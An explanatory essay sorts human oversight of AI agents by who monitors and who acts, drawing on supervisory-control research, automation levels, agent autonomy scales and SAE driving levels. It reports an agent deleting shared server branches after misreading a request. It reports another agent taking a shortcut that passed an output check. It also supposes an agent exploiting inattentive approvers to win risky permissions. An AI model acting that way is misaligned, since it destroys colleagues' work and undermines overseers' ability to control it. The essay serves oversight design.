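# Classifying human oversight of AI agents by who monitors and who acts

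## What are the separate jobs in overseeing an AI agent?

Human oversight of AI agents means supervising software that acts on someone's behalf, so that a person can recognise its failures and deal with them. Engineers studied the same kind of work in aircraft, power plants and factories decades before today's AI systems, and most AI governance frameworks now call for it. Oversight involves several jobs. Someone chooses the goal, someone may approve the steps, someone may watch for trouble, and someone has to answer for the result. Different people may do these jobs, and some jobs may be left undone. Any scheme for sorting oversight arrangements has to choose which of these jobs to sort by.

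### What an agent is and what it can reach

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, not only by answering. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between systems that answer and systems that act in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. An agent usually has two parts, which Passi and Singh (2026) describe in *The Oversight Fallacy* as a large language model and an action layer. The model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into a plan, and the action layer executes the plan with tools, memory and outside services. Passi and Singh point out that the user hands over both labour and discretion, meaning the judgment about how to achieve the goal.

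The model by itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how software turns that text into action. A programmer gives the model a list of available operations, such as running a command or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, with the operation's name and details. Separate software reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next call. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

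Before the agent's request is executed, the surrounding software can test it against a rule, pass it to a second model or show it to a person. But for some tools, including web search, Anthropic's own servers run the operation, and the call usually reaches the programmer's application only after it has finished.

The environment is everything those operations can read or change. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what its coding agent, Claude Code, can access: the project's files, its version history, any outside services the user has connected and any command the user could type. Those commands can reach databases, accounts the user can log in to and, through shared systems, the work of people who never asked for an agent and may not know that one is running. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit, but it takes none of databases,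 live deployments or other remote systems, where other people's work tends to be.

### One request, eight jobs

Programmers commonly keep shared code in a system called git, which records every version. A branch is a separate line of work where someone can try out a change without affecting the rest of the code. Branches can be stored on one programmer's machine, on a server the whole team uses, or on both. Old branches pile up, and programmers routinely delete them.

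Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select which to remove, and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The log also records an agent that did delete branches on a server after misreading an instruction. Anthropic attributes that incident to overeagerness. It also describes a related error, the honest mistake, in which an agent wrongly believes a shared branch is its own, though a colleague whose work was deleted would have trouble telling the two errors apart.

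When the delete command is ready but has not yet run, the user has set the goal, in four words that don't specify which branches to delete, how old they must be or where they are. The agent is carrying out the steps. The other jobs have not been assigned to anyone.

Monitoring means watching the agent and what it affects, while it works, to notice problems. Somebody could read the agent's commands as they go by and notice that it has gone to the server. Monitoring could also include watching the list of branches on the server, the automated builds that depend on them, and the messages from colleagues.

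Checking an agent's output and checking its steps catch different errors. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to average the movement speeds of a group of fruit flies. Its output fell within tolerance, so a person checking only the output would have passed it. When the researchers went back through the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The reverse could easily happen with the branches, where the commands might look tidy but a colleague's unfinished work would be missing from the server.

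Approving means allowing or refusing a proposed action before it runs. Here, a person reads the delete command and says yes or no. Intervening means pausing, redirecting or stopping work that is already under way. In Claude Code, the user can do this by pressing Escape, which cancels the running tool call.

Fallback requires more than that. It means taking over, or bringing things to a safe state, when the system can no longer cope. Suppose half the branches are gone and the agent's attempts at repair are making things worse. Somebody has to halt it, work out what is missing and restore the branches from copies still on colleagues' machines. A user who can stop the agent with one key may not know how to repair a git server. The term comes from automated driving, where SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a standard vocabulary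 from a body of vehicle engineers, treats driving and fallback as distinct functions and warns that the ability to do one does not guarantee the ability to do the other.

The eighth job is answering for the result, which means explaining to the colleague what happened to the branch and bearing the consequences. This job tends to go to the user by default because the user typed the request. Whether that is fair depends on who held the other jobs and whether they could do them.

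The overseer is the person assigned to monitor, approve or step in. In this example that is probably the user, but a team could also split the work, with one person approving deletions and another monitoring the server.

### Sheridan's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided supervision into separate jobs long before language models existed. He studied supervisory control, in which a person plans for, instructs, monitors and corrects an automated system instead of operating the process directly. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to an analogy with a boss who gives general directives and a staff who turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

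Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five functions:

1. Plan: decide what the computer should do, and when to shut it down.
2. Teach, or instruct: program the plan into the computer.
3. Monitor: watch the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments on the way.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic operation to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand.
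5. Learn: draw from the experience whatever will improve the next plan.

The functions follow one another at different speeds. Watching and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, going from intervening to new instructions takes longer, and going from learning to planning takes longer still. In the branches example, a glance at the screen might take seconds, and stopping the agent and rewording the request might take a minute or two. A month might pass before the user next cleans up and remembers to write "only on my machine".

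Most of the eight jobs fit these functions. Setting the goal is planning, and typing it in is teaching. Both kinds of watching are monitoring. Stepping in and taking over both count as intervening, though this grouping is a little coarse because they require such different skills. The computer carries out the steps. Baum and colleagues arrange the functions over an agent's run in much the same way, with planning and teaching before the agent acts, monitoring and intervening while it acts, and learning during the inspection afterwards.

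The five functions leave out two jobs, answering for the result and approving the agent's actions. Answering for the result is missing because the functions describe what a supervisor does, not who is responsible when something goes wrong. Approval doesn't fit the strict sense of supervisory control, in which the computer acts on new information with "only blanket authorization" from the supervisor. Step-by-step approval instead requires the supervisor's permission for each action. Of the five functions, teaching is the closest to approval. For example, a user who reads the delete command and replies "no, just the ones on my laptop" is completing an instruction that was too vague.

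In *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions instead of five, making diagnosis a separate job between monitoring and intervening. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, likewise has the supervisor detect and diagnose failures before taking over. Diagnosis in the branch example means deciding whether a drop in the number of branches on the server shows that the cleanup is going to plan or that a colleague's week of work is disappearing. The five-function list works well enough as long as monitoring includes interpreting what one sees.

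### Approving a step without watching what it does

Watching an AI agent and approving its outputs are separate jobs. A person can do either one without the other, though people often assume that whoever approves is also watching. Passi and Singh put both jobs under real-time monitoring, which includes observing the trace of an agent's actions and approving its intermediate outputs.

The approver of the delete command sees a prompt showing a command that contains a pattern for branch names. The approver can compare the command with the original request to judge whether it is what the user wanted, but may not be able to tell from the command alone which branches the pattern will match, who last worked on them, or whether one of them holds the only shared copy of unfinished work. Finding that out requires looking at the server. An approver can therefore read the prompt carefully, approve it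 in good faith, and still be wrong about the environment.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the riskier tool calls in place of a human approver, but it cannot look at the environment. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results that the tools return, mainly so that hostile instructions planted in a file or web page cannot influence its decision. A different filter scans those results for planted instructions, but not for damage. Anthropic accepts that removing the results limits what the reviewer can check. For example, if the agent proposes to act on a job using a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

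Anthropic says this blind approver would still block the branch deletion, because the request was vague and the action destructive and irreversible. This counts in favour of approval, since comparing an action with a request can catch a serious error without anyone looking at the server, though it misses errors that show up only there.

Approval covers a single step before it happens, but harm can build up over many steps. Baum and colleagues describe agents that take streams of small, low-stakes actions whose combined consequences can still be severe. Suppose an agent deletes branches one at a time and asks before each deletion. Every branch looks old, and the user says yes thirty times. The team then discovers that it has lost all the branches it kept for repairing earlier versions of its product. It would be hard to identify which approval was wrong. Someone looking at the server as a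 whole would have had a much better chance of noticing the problem by the tenth deletion.

A user can also watch an agent without being asked to approve its actions, following its commands as they run and staying ready to press the escape key to stop it. However, Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and that a well-designed system would therefore alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. A single delete command can also finish before the user presses the key.

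### Two classifications and what to ask of them

An action-based classification sorts oversight arrangements by who decides on or carries out the actions. In the branch example, it distinguishes a user who must approve the deletion before it runs (an approval gate), one who can only stop it (a veto switch) and one who has no say. A monitoring-based classification sorts arrangements by who is assigned to watch for problems, which may be the user, a colleague, another system or nobody. It can also distinguish a person who need not watch but must respond to an alarm, a condition called receptivity.

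Classifying oversight only by who acts or only by who monitors can miss differences that the other classification would show. For example, two teams might both let an agent delete branches without asking and be able to halt it at any time, but only one assigns an engineer to watch the server during the cleanup. Classifying by who acts would treat these teams as the same. Classifying by who monitors would likewise not distinguish between two users who are both told to watch the agent, even if one must also approve the deletion and the other can only interrupt it.

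A good classification of oversight should separate arrangements that differ in important ways, predict how each one fails, and identify who can be held responsible for the job. A reader who knows the category should know whether to worry about an approver who stops reading, a watcher whose attention drifts, or a stop command that comes too late. SAE International says its levels of driving automation should clarify the human's role and help lawmakers and regulators settle questions of scope, which is close to the first and third of these requirements. It does not list predicting failure as a purpose, but a classification of oversight would be of little use without it.

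The requirement for a name is the hardest to meet. SAE International defines a role by what a person is supposed to do under the system's design, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road still has the driver's role and is neglecting it. This rule is sensible because nobody could neglect a role that ended whenever they stopped performing it.

A design can also give someone a role that no one could fill. Passi and Singh warn that users of agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. It is fair to hold a person responsible for watching the branches only if they can see the server, have time to look, can tell a dead branch from a live one and have the authority to stop the agent. An accountability gap is a harm for which no party both had the means of prevention and can fairly be held accountable. One can easily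 arise when the user approves a pattern they cannot interpret, the team lead does not know that an agent is running, and the colleague who would have recognised the branch by name never sees the prompt.

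## How do the usual schemes sort oversight by who acts?

In the 1970s, engineers could already describe who decides on a step like the branch deletion. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways of controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms remotely, and ranked the ways a person and a computer can split a decision. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, lists them among the first to publish the idea that automation comes in degrees. Most later schemes, including those for AI agents, still sort oversight by how much the machine decides and does before a person has a say.

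### Ten levels for a single step

Sheridan and Verplank thought that fully autonomous robots were out of reach for undersea work, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefits without them. Their table of levels filled three pages. Later authors usually print a condensed list, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce. In outline:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
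2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
6. The computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
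9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

At level 5, the agent cleaning up branches shows the user its delete command and waits for approval. At level 6, it announces that it will delete the branches in, for example, thirty seconds unless the user vetoes it. If the user is away, the branches are deleted only at level 6. The veto therefore protects them only while somebody is paying attention, but the list doesn't specify who that should be.

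The original wording of level 6 came closer. At that level, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Johnson and colleagues point out that this phrase implies both a person who is following the computer's activity as it happens and a way to stop the computer. Yet the steps in the original table, which include requesting options, selecting an action, approving it and starting it, have no stop function. They also find an implied duty to monitor elsewhere in the table, because only the human can ask for options and only the computer reports back. The condensed version weakened even the hint in level 6, because it gives the user only a "restricted time" to object, which could be as short as two seconds.

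The table omits watching partly because it covers only decision making "for a single elemental decisive step", a limit stated in its full title. Deleting one branch is such a step, but cleaning up a server involves many. A user who approves thirty deletions has made thirty level 5 decisions, and a scale for single steps cannot show the gradual loss of the team's repair branches across them. Sheridan and Verplank did discuss monitoring in the same report, as part of supervisory control, but their table became far better known. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

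Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a ladder. A computer that filters the options may have more influence than the person who picks one, if the person cannot find out what else was possible, even though offering options sounds like a smaller role than choosing. Suppose the agent offers to delete server branches older than thirty days or older than ninety. The user decides, as level 3 requires, but never sees the option of deleting nothing.

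They propose asking at each step what the person and the machine need from each other. To approve an action, for instance, a person needs the computer's reasoning and some indication of its confidence. To follow the action, the person needs the status of the action and the environment. For the branch deletion, this analysis would show that the approver depends on the agent to list which branches the pattern matches, a dependence that "level 5" does not indicate.

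### Where monitoring once had a place

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the branch example, the agent lists the branches on the server, works out which ones are old, writes a pattern to select them and runs the command. A user who only approves the command leaves the first two stages entirely to the agent. If the user also opens the server's own list of branches and checks who last worked on each, they take back some of the acquiring and analysing. The level on the ten-level scale would stay the same, because the user still approves the command and the agent still runs it.

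The four-stage model can partly accommodate monitoring, since a monitor mostly acquires and analyses information. But the first two stages supply information for the next decision, whereas someone monitoring an agent also wants to know whether the agent itself is failing, including after the decision. A designer could also specify all four stages without assigning anyone to keep monitoring the agent.

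Summaries tend to omit even this much. The condensed list of ten levels that Johnson and colleagues discuss comes from the same paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. That list is about choosing and acting, so authors who copy it without the stages leave out the part about looking.

A year earlier, Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had included monitoring outright. They built their levels by allocating four functions to a person, a computer or both: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting the best option and implementing it. They were interested in intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and aware of what was going on. It would therefore be wrong to say that the older research on automation ignored watching. What Endsley and Kaber's scheme permits, however, is shared monitoring, and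 sharing can hide a problem. If the agent checks its own deletions and the user could also check them, monitoring belongs to both, and each may leave it to the other. (An agent does not get complacent in the way a person does, but its designers might.)

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley also class several jobs as out-of-the-loop work: deciding whether to intervene in a process, detecting a critical event, and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions. On this view, the person who approves the delete command is as far from the work as the person who watches the server, because neither operates the process.

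### User roles for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Their five roles run from operator, where the user has the most control, to observer. The table applies these roles to the branch cleanup and adds a column on watching, which follows from their descriptions but is not part of their framework.

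| User's role | How the cleanup might go | Controls the design must include | Who watches between decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user picks the branches and calls on the agent to write the command | The user manages the plan; the agent acts only when called on or approved | The user, who is directing the work |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a list, the user edits it and they divide the work | Control can pass both ways; both can see progress | Probably the user, though without a stated duty |
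| Consultant | The agent plans the cleanup and asks which projects are still active | A way for the user to give detailed feedback | Unclear; the user can pause the agent |
| Approver | The agent chooses the branches and asks before consequential deletions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can change | Nobody in particular |
| Observer | The agent deletes whatever it judges to be old | An emergency off-switch | The user may read activity logs, but need not |

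The name "observer" is misleading because this user has no duty to observe. The user can read the agent's logs and shut it down, but cannot redirect it. Feng and colleagues say that good monitoring tools will be critical for knowing when to use the off-switch, but they leave open which tools this user should have. This is a large gap, because an off-switch does little to protect the branches if no one reads the log until the next morning.

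The approver also has a narrower job than the name suggests, and has to deal with the agent only when it gets stuck, lacks a password or wants permission for a consequential action. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve without thinking, and that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this to get permission for risky actions. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. This doubt applies to the agent that wrongly believes a colleague's branch is its own, since it might not consider deleting the branch consequential and so never ask for permission.

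Under one proposal, an independent body would issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. "Assisted evaluations" would help determine that level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a standby user begins to help. At first the user only approves or rejects actions, then gets more involved in each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The user logs each kind of help, and the level is determined by the least help the agent needs to reach the threshold.

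This procedure can measure how much an agent needs from people, but it would miss silent watching. If an agent finishes every task alone, it gets the same rating whether its standby user watches each command or reads the news. Feng and colleagues set out to classify autonomy, and their definition counts light supervision as a form of user involvement, yet supervision has no effect on the score.

### Borrowing the driving levels

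Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt vehicle engineers' six levels of driving automation. They describe each level by what the agent can do and what remains for the principal, the person or group directing it. At A.0 the agent can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task and the principal directly oversees the rest. At A.2 it handles a range of tasks while the principal "must remain engaged and be ready to take control at any time". At A.3 it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it works alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. At A.5 it does everything without oversight or control.

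The A.2 description comes closest to assigning somebody to watch the branch cleanup, since a user could hardly stay engaged and ready without following what the agent was doing. A.3 drops that requirement. The user has to answer a question, perhaps about whether to include the shared server, but the description doesn't specify what the user does between questions. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary of the driving levels, the driver at level 3 is ready to take control. When they adapted that level to agents, they required the user to be available to make decisions instead.

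Under A.4, oversight applies when the agent behaves abnormally, so someone or something must first notice the abnormal behaviour. If the agent starts deleting active branches, it is unlikely to report this as abnormal, because it has classified them as old.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an agent can gain autonomy only if "external direction or oversight" becomes less frequent or weaker. This is true of direction almost by definition, but less obviously true of monitoring. If a team stopped approving deletions and assigned an engineer to watch the server instead, the agent would have more freedom to act and would also be watched more closely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves suggest that agents acting independently may need more rigorous monitoring than agents following a fixed workflow. Their levels can help a team decide how much monitoring to arrange, but the team would have to record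 separately who does it.

They do provide a separate measure of efficacy, which a scale of autonomy lacks. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its environment is. Deleting a branch on the team's server can hurt more people than deleting one on a laptop, even if both deletions involve the same approval. Any classification by who acts or who watches would need a similar measure alongside it.

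More recent work on agents still centres on autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. The paper also describes a user study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure of their own role when working with agents. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go. The study suggests that people need to know their own job as well as how independent the agent is, though it does not show that better labels would have helped.

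### The gate and the switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the most precise version of sorting by action. It starts with the ambiguity of "human in the loop", which researchers apply both to a person who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. The learning system can't proceed without the labels, whereas the hiring recommendation goes through whether or not the manager acts.

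Baum and Laux define a person as *in the loop* of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process produces its output by default, meaning when nobody outside the process steps in, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override the output or the process. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

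The user who must approve the delete command is a gate, and the one who can only press Escape is a switch. The same difference separates levels 5 and 6 of the old scale. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in kind, even though it is numbered like any other step. They are right, because moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the user does nothing, while moving from level 4 to level 5 changes how much work the computer does.

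The label depends on which process it describes. If the agent lists branches and inspects their history freely but asks before deleting, the same user is a gate for the deletion and a switch for everything else. The label also conflicts with the older usage. Baum and Laux place an approver in the loop because the process needs that person in order to continue, but Kaber and Endsley would place the same approver outside it because the approver isn't engaged in running the process.

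Baum and Laux separate a person who can intervene before an output takes effect from one who reviews it later and can correct only future behaviour. They add a third arrangement, setting limits in advance. The first distinction depends on whether the output has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. If the agent marks branches for deletion and holds them until a weekly review, the reviewer can still save them and so counts as intervening in time. A reviewer who reads the log after the branches are deleted can correct only what the agent does next.

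Suppose an engineer watches the server throughout the cleanup, checks each deletion, finds nothing wrong and rightly leaves the agent alone. According to Baum and Laux, she was a gate if the deletions needed her endorsement to go ahead, however routine that endorsement was. If they did not, her watching had no causal effect on which branches were deleted. Baum and Laux still deny that she was idle, because her watching certifies the result and means that a bad deletion *would have been* prevented. They say that this kind of watchful restraint makes up much of effective oversight, but they place its value outside the causal classification, among the norms that the classification is meant to serve.

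Sorting by action does not distinguish an engineer who is awake from one who is asleep beside the Escape key. Both count as switches, because the sleeping engineer could also have stopped the agent, in the sense that it was possible for her to press the key. They differ in what each would have noticed, and that difference is the whole reason for having an engineer there.

Baum and Laux account for this difference by separately defining a "human overseer" as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the process consciously and to intervene, if necessary, so as to reduce risk substantially. The sleeping engineer does not meet this definition, and neither does the user who clicks "approve" without reading. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight always means acting as a switch, and that a person who is also a gate holds two distinct roles. They warn that taking part in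 the process may reduce the distance that person needs to criticise it.

That conclusion is a little too simple. An approver who studies the server, understands the pattern and refuses the command has monitored the process, and has reduced the risk by acting as a gate. Baum and Laux can reply that she was an overseer when she studied the server and a gate when she refused. This is consistent, but it separates the refusal from the monitoring that made it worthwhile. In practice, it seems better to record both that the deletion could not proceed without her and that she was assigned to watch.

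They also ask whether a person's judgment is independent of the system. Assigning someone to watch the system or giving them the power to approve its actions doesn't guarantee this. A user who learns about the branches only from the agent's summary may repeat its mistake, and over time may come to see the server as the agent presents it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually absorbed the predictions of an automated warning system. The clinician can still override the system but may no longer notice what it misses.

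### The case for sorting by action

One advantage of classifying oversight by who acts is that decisions leave evidence. When a user approves a delete command, the software can store the command, the time and the user's account. If a colleague later complains, the team can find out who approved it. Monitoring leaves much less evidence. A log can show that a page was open on somebody's screen, but if nothing went wrong, there may be no sign of whether that person was reading it.

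Software can also enforce a gate by holding a tool call until an approval arrives, and a developer can test before release that no deletion gets through without one. Software cannot make a user look carefully at the server. Action-based categories are therefore attractive to anyone who has to certify agents or write a contract about them. Feng and colleagues' independent body could run an agent to see whether it stops to ask, but it would have to study the people at each workplace to learn whether they were watching.

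Legal rules, too, often depend on who made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require a person in the decision chain. A gate makes it clear who decided. Baum and Laux object that a gate may meet the requirement too easily, since a person who rubber-stamps every output is still in the chain. They contrast Article 22 with the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight.

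Sorting by action is less useful for predicting how an arrangement will fail. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with Kaber, another researcher in the field, that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often differ from what happens in real workplaces. A category such as "approver" helps identify one danger, that the person will approve requests without thinking, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is or what the approver will notice while the agent works between requests.

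## How did driving and aviation come to assign roles by who watches?

At motorway speed, a person or system has to watch the road continuously. Vehicle engineers therefore had to specify who or what watches between decisions, which most schemes for AI agents do not specify. In January 2014, SAE International published levels of driving automation with a separate column for monitoring. Airlines had already begun to rename the second pilot's role after the job of monitoring, and British lawmakers later referred to monitoring in the definition of a self-driving vehicle.

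### Six levels and three jobs

SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a two-page summary of the 2014 standard J3016, sets out the levels of driving automation in a table. For each level, the table shows who steers and controls speed, who monitors the driving environment, and who provides the fallback. The last column lists the driving modes the system can handle, such as motorway cruising or slow traffic jams.

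| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring | Fallback | Driving modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Some |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Some |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Driver | Some |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Some |
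| 5, full automation | System | System | System | All |

At levels 2 and 3, the system steers and controls speed, and the driver provides the fallback. The two levels differ only in who monitors the road, so a level 2 driver has to watch it while a level 3 driver can look away. Sorting cars by who works the controls would miss this difference.

Levels 3 and 4 assign control and monitoring the same way and differ only in fallback. Sorting by who monitors would therefore merge them, although of the two, only a level 3 car depends on a person to take over.

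The table's control column divides the levels into three groups (level 0, level 1, and levels 2 to 5). The monitoring column divides them into two, with the break between levels 2 and 3, and the fallback column also divides them into two, with the break between levels 3 and 4. Even together, the three columns don't separate level 4 from level 5, which differ only in the driving modes they cover. SAE International used monitoring for the two headings that divide the table, but the table supports recording control, monitoring and fallback separately rather than sorting by monitoring alone.

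The levels also form a single ranked order only because SAE International left out some arrangements. Three possible entries for control, two for monitoring and two for fallback make twelve combinations, and the table uses five. For example, no row has a person steering while the system monitors, because the standard excludes systems that only give warnings or intervene momentarily. That arrangement is common in software, where a programmer might delete branches by hand while an automated check monitors the server for unusual deletions. A classification for AI agents could use the table's columns without its numbered levels.

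A table for AI agents would also need a column for approval, which the driving table lacks. A car can't stop at every bend to wait for permission, so vehicle engineers had little use for an approval step.

If watching the road counts as an action, levels 2 and 3 also differ in who acts. SAE International's definitions support counting it. They treat monitoring as part of the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of driving, and under them the system performs part of that task at level 2 and all of it at level 3. But anyone who sorts the two levels by action on this basis still has to record who watches.

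### How the 2016 revision redefined watching

In 2016, SAE International replaced the monitoring column with one for "object and event detection and response". This covers carrying out the response as well as detecting, recognising and classifying what is on the road and preparing to respond. The levels kept their names, numbers and functional distinctions, but the table's headings now separate levels where the driver performs some or all of the driving task from levels where the system performs all of it.

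The old entry for level 2 was too simple. A level 2 system detects some objects and events itself, and the driver has to catch the ones it can't recognise or deal with. SAE International therefore describes the driver as *completing* the detection and response.

The new column is more accurate about cars but less useful for agents, because it combines watching with acting. A driver who sees a pedestrian can also brake, but a colleague who sees a branch disappear from the server may have no way to stop the agent deleting it. The 2014 version would show that problem more clearly because it gives monitoring its own column.

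The revision also distinguishes four kinds of monitoring by what the monitor looks at. The last column of this table shows how each applies to the branch cleanup.

| What to monitor | Level 2 | Level 3 | In the branch cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The car may check the driver's attention | The car may check that the user is ready | Whether the overseer opens the log at all |
| The driving environment | Driver, with some help from the system | System | The branches on the server, and the builds that depend on them |
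| The vehicle's performance | Driver, who must notice evident faults | User, who must notice evident faults | The network connection and the git software |
| The automation's performance | Driver | System, which checks itself | The agent's commands |

"The user is watching the agent" could refer to any of the last three rows. A user who reads every command is monitoring the automation but not the environment. The first row covers checking on the overseer, which schemes for agents seldom mention. SAE International considers this check useful mainly at levels 2 and 3, because field evidence had shown little misuse below level 2 and a level 4 car can reach safety without its user.

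Monitoring can be intermittent. Drivers of ordinary cars look away to tune the radio or adjust the heating, and SAE International accepts this as long as they check the road often enough to drive competently. An engineer could likewise monitor a slow agent by checking the server every few minutes, but an agent that can delete forty branches in a second acts too fast for this.

### Hearing an alarm without watching for it

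At level 3, the person in the driver's seat is a "fallback-ready user", who need not monitor the road but must be receptive. SAE International defines receptivity as the ability to focus attention reliably and appropriately in response to a stimulus. For example, a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it. By contrast, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, must watch both the road and the cruise control rather than wait for an alert.

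Two of the standard's examples show the limits of receptivity. In one, part of the steering linkage breaks and the car pulls sharply to the left. The level 3 user should feel this and take over, even if the system issues no request. In the other, the glass falls out of the left side mirror. The user probably won't notice, and SAE International doesn't expect them to, because the failure isn't apparent to somebody who isn't looking.

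Receptivity works only if something else detects the problem or the problem is obvious even to a distracted person. A deleted branch is less obvious, more like the mirror glass than the broken steering. A user answering email while the agent works can respond when the agent asks whether to include the shared server, but nothing will draw the user's attention to a deletion that the agent doesn't ask about.

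The rule that a neglectful driver still has the driver's role applies to receptivity too, so a level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep remains the fallback-ready user. SAE International bases this on the principle that manufacturers assign levels. No set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what the manufacturer tells users to do. A feature designed for level 5 stays level 5 even if it fails on one particular road.

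The principle makes a monitoring role weak evidence of what anyone is actually doing, and it lets the manufacturer decide who has to watch. In an interview with Brooke and Visnic (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the standard's committee, classed General Motors' Super Cruise as level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. The system steers and controls speed without the driver's hands on the wheel, but it uses a camera to check the driver's face and switches off if the driver isn't paying enough attention. Wendling thought a company that advertised such a system as level 3 would risk serious liability. She also rejected the marketing term "level 2-plus", because drivers either have to keep paying attention or they don't.

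SAE International's 2021 edition kept the six levels, the rule about the neglectful driver, the fire-alarm example and the four kinds of monitoring. Its additions included a distinction between remote driving and remote assistance, which Wendling explained with the case of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If a person in an operations centre steers the car around the vehicle with a joystick, that is remote driving and the car is level 3. If the person sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the car is level 4. Both people might be looking at the same camera feed, so knowing who watches would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

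### When the driver does not take over

When a level 3 system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene. Under the 2016 standard, it keeps driving for at least several seconds and then disengages after "an appropriate time", which leaves nobody controlling the car if the driver has not responded.

Inagaki and Sheridan criticised this arrangement in 2018. (Sheridan is the engineer who helped to devise the ten levels of automation.) They compared several ways for a car to request help, using expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over in time, *a* the benefit when that happens, *b* the benefit when the car handles the fallback itself, and *c* the cost when nobody controls the car. Three of their designs then compare as follows:

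- **The car disengages after a fixed time, whatever the driver does.** The expected utility is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*.
- **The car disengages only once the driver has taken over, and otherwise tries to reach safety itself.** The expected utility is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.
- **The driver may refuse, with probability *v*, in which case the car handles the fallback, but silence still leads to disengagement.** The expected utility is *pa* + *vb* − (1 − *p* − *v*)*c*.

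Subtracting the first formula from the second gives (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), the advantage of a car that keeps control until someone takes over. Subtracting the first from the third gives *v*(*b* + *c*), the value of being able to refuse. Inagaki and Sheridan's fourth design, which disengages almost at once, ranks last because drivers have less time to respond and those who do take over are likely to drive worse.

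Invented figures can illustrate how much the harm from an uncontrolled car matters. If nine drivers in ten take over, and *a* is 1, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 20, the car that disengages regardless has an expected utility of −1.1, and the car that keeps control has 0.98. The third design reaches about −0.27 if four drivers in a hundred use the option to refuse. Its utility is still negative because the other six in a hundred who don't take over give no answer.

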